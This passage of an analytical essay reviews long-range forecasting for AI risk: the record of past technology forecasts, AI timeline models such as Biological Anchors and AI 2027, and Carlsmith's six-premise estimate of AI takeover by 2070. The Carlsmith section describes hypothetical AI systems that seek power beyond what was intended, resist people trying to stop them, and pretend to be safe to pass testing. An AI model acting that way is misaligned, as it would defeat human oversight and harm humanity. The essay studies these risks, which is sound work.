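Before the 25-year results appeared, Muehlhauser looked for larger and more varied collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 counts. A forecast that researchers will "solve alignment" by 2040 would be hard to score for the same reason.

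Some precise forecasts are also hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The count depends on where city boundaries are drawn, and the available sources had no figures for 2000 itself.

Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities either, so nobody can check their calibration. Many long-range forecasting exercises also had no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little incentive to be accurate.

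A bad scoring rule can also make good forecasts look wrong. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, which scored each one as a guess at the year when something would first happen. One forecaster predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. A 1975 forecast about the antennas deep-space stations would have in 1985 counted as 13 years off because the stations already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study's totals.

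### Inventions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight technologists to rate the forecasts, and they judged about 45 accurate. The best included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

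Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, took this to mean that they expected about that share of the innovations to come true. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. But it is not entirely clear from the wording how confident they were. Muehlhauser also noted that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same list, so it is hard to say whether getting 45 right took any skill.

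About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright suggested that people in 1967 could already see the cost of computing falling steadily and could extend the trend. One of the nine fields might have come out well ahead by luck, but a later study found a similar pattern.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1 for how far it had come true. A technology counted as available if it had passed its tests as a working system, was on sale or was in at least experimental use anywhere in the developed world. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts averaged 0.87 for information technology, such as sensors and cyber warfare, and 0.65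 for physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles.

The 0.76 is not the probability that a long-range technology forecast will be right. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess. They also removed qualifications, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available", which holds the forecasters to claims they hadn't made. Their list contains opposing forecasts about laser weapons and about electromagnetic guns, so at least one in each pair had to be wrong. They did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast, though they acknowledge that such misses matter just as much. Someone preparing for AI risks could likewise be right about every danger on a list and still be unprepared for one missing from it.

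Famous successes are even less informative, because people remember the forecasters who were right, even if they were only lucky. If 1,000 writers each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. In 2014 journalists praised Isaac Asimov's predictions from 1964, but Kott and Perconti knew of no systematic scoring of them.

Quantities that change slowly are easier to forecast than inventions. Muehlhauser's examples of precise wording include a 1980 forecast that there would be 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. More than half of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, so demographers only needed to estimate births and deaths over 20 years. People forecasting human hibernation had no such starting point, and neither do people forecasting a method for aligning superhuman AI.

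### Comparing one horizon with another

A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, seems to show that accuracy falls steeply at longer horizons. About 38% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% succeeded beyond that. The long-range forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time, so a 20-year forecast could be off by six years, but a 5-year forecast by only 18 months.

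But the short-range and long-range forecasts were about different things. People may make five-year forecasts about products that are nearly ready and 20-year forecasts about ideas that may never work. If so, some of the drop in accuracy comes from harder subjects, which might have been just as hard to forecast five years ahead.

The bias can also go the other way if the long-range questions are easy. Suppose Tetlock had added 100 countries like Iceland to his 21 nuclear candidates, and every forecaster had correctly given them 0%. The experts' 25-year Brier score would have improved from 0.05 to below 0.01, even though they knew nothing more. The score from always forecasting 0% would also have improved, from 0.12 to 0.02, so a raw score means little unless it is compared with the score from a simple rule like this.

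The Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock helped run for the US intelligence community, tested forecasts over shorter periods. According to unpublished results that Open Philanthropy reproduced, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance roughly a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This is consistent with the best forecasters' accuracy declining gradually as they forecast further ahead. However, only questions open for more than a year could contribute to the one-year figure, so the one-year and four-month figures may reflect different mixes of questions.

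Scores from public forecasting sites can also mislead. Metaculus opened in 2015, so it has no scored forecasts that look more than about 11 years ahead, and its longer-range questions tend to resolve sooner when the answer is "yes". For example, 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 2050?" might each correctly be given a 30% chance. By 2026, ten of the events have happened and the other 90 questions are still open, because most of them can't resolve as "no" until 2050. An analyst who scores only the resolved questions would find that all ten events happened and wrongly conclude that 30% was far too low. Questions about AI milestones are especially prone to this bias because a milestone can be reached early, but nobody can be sure it was missed until the deadline.

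### From common events to rare ones

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average of 11% and the non-experts 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but that outcome was only about 1.1 times as likely under the experts' estimate as under the non-experts'.

If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 compared with 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that this will happen to top forecasters whenever a disaster strikes that experts had taken less seriously than other people had. The experts' record of forecasting which countries would build nuclear weapons is some reason to listen to them about nuclear war, since both involve knowing how governments treat these weapons. But a war could also start through a false alarm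 or a leader's panic, and forecasting weapons programmes doesn't test anyone's judgement of those. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap between predicting AI milestones and predicting extinction.

On average, the experts gave a 40% chance of nuclear war within 100 years and the non-experts gave 42%, so trusting the better forecasters would barely have changed the longest-range estimate.

The study also can't show whether people can judge very small long-range risks. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding chances below 5% down to zero. Someone who believed 4% and someone who believed one in a million therefore gave the same answer, and 65% of all answers were zero. Many disagreements about AI catastrophe are over probabilities in this range.

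Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for rare disasters because it distinguishes small probabilities more sharply. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and almost 1), but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. The larger penalty gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a risk, but the logarithmic score separates the two forecasts clearly only if the disaster happens.

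The record is most useful for the parts of the alignment problem that change steadily, such as the available computing power or the number of alignment researchers. Forecasts of these made ten or more years ahead could well beat a simple rule. Whether researchers will find a method that works on superhuman AI is more like the questions on Kahn and Wiener's list, where high confidence was a poor guide. Forecasting a catastrophe would be more like forecasting nuclear war, but with even less history to learn from, and that stays true if advanced AI arrives within years.

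## Models that forecast when advanced AI will arrive

Any estimate of whether alignment research will finish in time depends on when advanced AI arrives, and people have been predicting that date since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

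In the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied, experts often disagreed by half a century about when AI would arrive. The predicted waiting times still clustered, with 34 predictions placing AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that technologists expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions they could test, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

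### Experts and failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column they had taken to mean "expert" apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore each counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

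Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. In a cleaned-up version of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median prediction since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The first group had only 13 people and the second had 16. We also can't tell from the gap which group knows more, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

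The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the full set, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent predictions suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a flaw in that inference. Failed predictions tend to be short-range because many longer-range ones haven't reached their predicted dates yet. Suppose forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 each made three predictions, for 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, and AI had still not arrived in 2011. Six of the nine predictions would have failed, and half of those six would be 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine.

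Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which suggests that forecasters learned little from the years in between. But predicting the same wait each time isn't always a mistake. Someone who thought AI had a 3% chance of arriving each year would always put the median wait at about 23 years, however many years had passed without it arriving.

Armstrong and Sotala thought people were better at predicting progress that comes from accumulated work ("grind") than progress that depends on insight. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers became powerful enough. This treats AI progress as grind, but few of them had argued for that assumption.

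### Cotra's Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more careful forecast of this kind, called Biological Anchors. She estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarised her forecast in 2022.

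Cotra first estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, the training would need with 2020 methods. Since nobody had trained such a model, she used the human brain as a guide and weighted six ways of making the comparison.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
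| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network with feedback in weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
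| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. The "horizon" in three of the anchors is how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might need years. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

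She then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends determine the growth of "effective computation", the amount of computation available to developers, adjusted for the efficiency of their algorithms.

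A simplified version shows how the model produces a date:

years to wait = doublings needed ÷ doublings per year

1. GPT-3, the most demanding AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor needs 300 billion times as much, which is about 38 doublings.
2. Falling prices add 0.4 doublings a year, rising spending adds 0.5, and better algorithms add about 0.4, for a total of 1.3.
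3. Dividing 38 by 1.3 gives 29 years, so the date is 2049.

Cotra's own calculation used a full range of values for each anchor, capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, and limited how far prices could fall. It gave an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### One wrong growth rate

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with later developments. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast about ten years earlier, to 2043.

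Most of Cotra's assumptions held up. AI improved largely because companies bought more computation, and her forecasts of spending and prices were close. She and Davidson didn't allow for longer training runs, but their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency actually grew by about 200% a year.

Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a general ability that no system has yet.

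The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains for AlexNet's task, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room for improvement.

In the simplified calculation, replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with the measured one moves the date from 2049 to 2035. The computing power used for training also grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year, faster than the calculation assumes. With both rates corrected, and the formula and required computation unchanged, effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 a year and the date becomes 2031.

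The date moves so far because closing the gap takes 38 doublings. Each doubling takes about nine months at the original growth rate and three and a half months at the corrected one, and that difference of under six months adds up to 18 years over 38 doublings. By comparison, the long-horizon anchor needs about 300 times as much computation as the medium-horizon one, but at the original growth rate that adds less than seven years. A persistent error in a growth rate can therefore change the forecast of a model like this more than a large error in the computation required.

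These simplified dates are not forecasts, because companies can't multiply their spending indefinitely, and slower growth would push the dates back. At the corrected rate, developers would have reached the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but no transformative AI appeared. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight because she suspected it was too low.

Cotra's 2052 median can't be scored until the event happens. Alexander no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, but he is comparing her forecast with newer forecasts. Cotra also gave a 10% chance to 2031 or earlier, so an arrival in 2031 would be surprising under her model but wouldn't refute it. She published her inputs, so Crox and Alexander could find the worst one and see how much it mattered, which nobody can do for the bare dates in Armstrong and Sotala's database.

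### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Astral Codex Ten's review *Biological Anchors* noted that Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did. He also rejected her way of estimating the date in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which presents his case as a series of imaginary conversations. One is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

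Yudkowsky argued that when advanced AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only available computing power can be plotted as a smooth curve. He thought the amount of computation the brain performs was no better a guide to the date than its power consumption of about 20 watts. Engineers have long been able to supply a computer with 20 watts, and nobody would use that to predict when AI will arrive.

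He also doubted that a steady halving of the computation required could represent the effect of new ideas. By Cotra's rule, researchers using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power it used. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and more computing power would not have supplied the missing methods.

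Alexander also found the answer suspicious because the writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report pointed to 2050. This match is a reason to check whether she unconsciously chose inputs that gave a respectable date, but it isn't evidence that she did. The largest error Alexander found had a documented source, the AlexNet study and her adjustment to it.

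If advanced AI arrives in the next decade or so, Yudkowsky will have been right that Cotra's dates were too late. He was also right that the weakest part of her model was its forecast of the growth of knowledge, which she misjudged. But he thought her estimates of the computation needed were almost uninformative, and the evidence so far favours Cotra on that point. Companies have made AI much more capable by adding computation, and Alexander thinks her anchors fit the progress since 2020 well.

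Yudkowsky also guessed that scaling up the GPT design with 2021 training methods would stop bringing much improvement at around the level of GPT-4. AI has since gone well beyond that level, but developers also introduced new training methods, so this progress doesn't clearly test his guess.

He noticed a tension in his own argument. If a method gives almost no information about when AI will arrive, it is hard to see how anyone could know that its estimate is too late. He conceded that this point had some force and separated his two claims. He thought the method was uninformative, and he expected AI earlier because of his own picture of AI research. Someone who accepted only the first claim should have spread their probability more widely around 2050, without moving it earlier.

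### AI 2027 and the time-horizon curve

Cotra's model starts from what goes into AI, while more recent models often start from what AI can do, measured by its time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

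From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models (the length of task, measured in human working time, that they complete half the time) doubled about every seven months. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours, compared with a few seconds for the best models of early 2020. Going from four hours to a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would require nine more doublings. That would take a little over five years at seven months per doubling, or three years at four months.

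*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on a model of this type. The forecasters extended the time-horizon trend until AI could fully automate coding, then estimated how quickly the automated coders would speed up AI research. In the published scenario, this led to superintelligence by the end of 2027.

Titotal criticized both the shape of the time-horizon curve and its parameters. In one version of the curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the first nine take 43 months instead of 63, and the curve reaches infinity after 70 months.

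With a curve like this, the forecast date depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is now. If today's horizon were four minutes instead of four hours, and the next doubling still took seven months, AI would reach year-long tasks about three and a half years later if the doubling time stayed constant, but only about one year later if doublings accelerated. The assumed acceleration therefore affects the date more than the starting measurement does.

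There are reasons to expect the length of tasks AI can complete to double faster over time. A person who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. AI may also speed up the research behind them. But these reasons don't establish how large the acceleration is, and a constant rate and a slightly accelerating one can fit a short series of past measurements almost equally well.

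The forecasters have acknowledged an error in the curve they originally displayed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares METR's measurements with that curve and with a central path that the April 2025 model produced for a scenario at *AI 2027*'s speed. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken curve and 1.04 times as fast as on the central path, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The group has since built a new model, which would have given a figure between the two.

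### Grading the 2025 predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's other numerical predictions for 2025 in the same way. A score of 1 meant that events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 meant that they moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data suggested "more like 75%".

The total combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, instead of in June as predicted.

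The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging the categories in different ways gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures. They were grading their own work, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet so others could choose different weights.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. At 75% of the pace, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and they moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for this.

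These calculations use the pace of progress in benchmarks, revenue and computing power to predict a different kind of event. Grading the predictions for 2025 did not test how much automated coders would speed up research, because no company had fully automated its coding. The grades are good evidence that the forecasters could roughly predict one year of AI progress, but the forecast of superintelligence within about a year of automated coding depends on the model's untested assumptions about that speedup.

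### Benchmarks and real research work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in November 2026 that task-length benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI and Google had released data on how often their AI succeeded at internal tasks of different lengths. Naam used the data to estimate an 80% time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the AI's tools.

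Naam compared the Google and OpenAI figures with horizons that people had inferred from general capability scores using METR's results. The inferred horizons were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which were 41 and 33 times his figures. The figure in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, whereas real work is messier.

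Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It measures how long they take a generally skilled programmer, but an expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. If the tasks inside OpenAI are timed at such an expert's speed, the factor of 33 could shrink to about three. Company staff may also give AI different kinds of work from those in METR's tests. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a nine-hour benchmark result doesn't mean AI can do nine hours of a researcher's job, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

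A fixed gap would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about three years if each takes seven months, and less than two years if each takes four. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the forecasts' error will grow each year. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the data come from one company.

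Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable figures. METR examined Anthropic's internal capability index and estimated that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR thought AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because AI that speeds up research can help produce better AI, which speeds up research further, whereas spending eventually reaches a limit.

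### The current spread of dates

Most forecasters now give earlier dates than Cotra did in 2020. By 2022, she had moved her median to 2040. But current forecasts refer to different events and depend on different assumptions, so they can't be compared directly.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Assumption or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median of 2029 | Superintelligence follows about a year later |
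| Lifland, February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median in the early 2030s | Superintelligence follows about two years later |
| Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AGI | Late 2020s to 2040s | His summary of the main debate, leaving out people who expect current methods to fail |
| Ord in *Broad Timelines* | AI that transforms the world | 3 to 100 years away | An 80% range that covers many views |

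Kokotajlo could be right about coding in 2029 even if the transformation Ord describes is still decades away. Software is unusually easy for AI to learn because programs can often be tested automatically, while changing the rest of the economy involves factories, laws and people's willingness to use the technology. Alexander's range is narrower than Ord's partly because it leaves out the possibility that current methods stop working.

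OpenAI's internal data could soon help separate the faster forecasts from the slower ones. Starting from Naam's estimate of 16 minutes, the 80% horizon in that data would pass two hours within a year if it doubled every four months, but would reach only about half an hour if it doubled once a year.

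## Models that multiply steps into a probability of catastrophe

To estimate how likely advanced AI is to lead to disaster, rather than when it will arrive, some analysts describe a route to disaster as a chain of steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call deduction from a model, except that the inputs are one person's judgements instead of measurements.

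The best-known model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the argument was right.

### The six premises

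Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. "Advanced" means they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. "Planning" means they make plans and carry them out, and "strategically aware" means they understand what they would gain by having power over people. He worries that because money, influence and computing power help with almost any goal, a system with a faulty goal may seek power that nobody meant it to have and work against anyone who tries to stop it.

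Each credence in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
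| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% in the fifth row is therefore the chance that an AI takeover follows if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance of a takeover by 2070.

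Carlsmith was least sure how to think about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing might expose most systems that don't, unless they successfully pretend to be safe. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought the least responsible developers would take the risk anyway. That premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Damage on that scale is still far short of the end of human control, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%.

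In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had revised. Raising the third premise to 60% and the fifth to 55% would have brought the total above 10%, but so would many other combinations. Kruel had also complained that he could not tell what lay behind the Singularity Institute's figures.

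### How far the product moves

Carlsmith wrote that the numbers "should be held very lightly". He didn't think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market, and he gave figures mainly because words such as "significant risk" would have made it harder to see where people disagreed. He suspected that detailed pictures of the future like his are usually wrong. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

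Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result:

- Lowering every premise by ten percentage points gives 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 1.6%.
- Raising every premise by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1, or about 12.7%.

The two results differ by a factor of eight, although few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% for any of these premises. If the errors were independent, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and the product would typically be off by a factor of only about 1.6. But someone with a gloomy view of AI companies will probably raise the probabilities of several premises at once. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

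The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021, because many forecasters expect advanced AI long before 2070 and AI agents already plan and run experiments for many hours at a time. Setting those two alone to 100% raises the product only to 9.9%. Any further increase has to come from the premises about control, which an earlier arrival could also affect by leaving less time for alignment research.

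### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, and 12 of them allowed their reviews to be published. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. The spread, especially for each premise, is more informative than the median, which doesn't measure expert opinion because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers. The table compares Carlsmith with five of the reviewers: the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

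| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
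| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agreed that people would be able to build such systems by 2070. They disagreed most about whether safe systems would be much harder to build and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Kokotajlo thought that people might get no useful warning and might respond badly to any warning they did get. Their final estimates alone, 0.00002% for Thorstad and 65% for Kokotajlo, would not have shown where they disagreed or why.

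### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that estimates built from many steps tend to be too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three reasons.

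One problem is that people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier steps happening. Suppose a team must win four matches, and it is equally likely to be strong, winning 80% of its matches, or weak, winning 20%. Its chance of winning any one match is 50%, and multiplying the four chances together gives about 6%. But a team that has won three matches is almost certainly strong, so its chance of winning the fourth is 79%. The true chance of four wins is about 21%, more than three times as high. In the same way, a trillion dollars of damage would be strong evidence about how careless developers are and how hard the systems are to correct, so it should greatly raise the credence in Carlsmith's fifth premise. It is hard to judge from outside whether he already allowed for this in his 40%.

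Yudkowsky's second reason is that people treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. His third is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who gives 80% to each of ten steps gets 11% overall, and twenty steps give 1%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

Kaufman wrote his post because Yudkowsky had called one of his estimates, about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no serious alternative route. He had also decided in advance how high the result would have to be for him to sign up, which made it harder to steer the estimate toward the answer he wanted. But he admitted that his first version included so many "other" ways to fail that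 they added up to 75%.

He also defended the method in general, because listing the steps makes people think about obstacles they would otherwise skip. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count thousands of visitors at each step and correct its figures, which nobody can do for Carlsmith's premises, so the comparison supports the method less when the probabilities are guesses.

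If each probability is correct given the earlier steps, the product is correct, however many steps there are. A person can check the product against a direct estimate of the overall probability, and a gap between the two means that their beliefs need re-examining. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. In 2023, a group of 21 superforecasters reviewed the argument. Their median answers for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the whole was 1%. Part of that second gap may arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

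Carlsmith knew of the objection and rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He thought this did little to rule out bias, since he was used to the longer version and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also pointed out that with fewer steps, a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

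### Other routes to disaster

The six premises describe one kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith accepted that their product was a lower bound even for disasters caused by power-seeking AI, because someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without all three APS properties. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also left out people using AI to seize power, and failures in which AI does lasting harm without seeking power. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he included every existential catastrophe involving AI.

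Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave the estimate of more than 77%, would instead multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, because he thinks most possible outcomes are disasters and survival requires many things to go right. If survival has five requirements and each has a 70% chance of being met given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is about 17% and the chance of disaster is about 83%. With this structure, moderate probabilities produce a high estimate of disaster instead of a low one.

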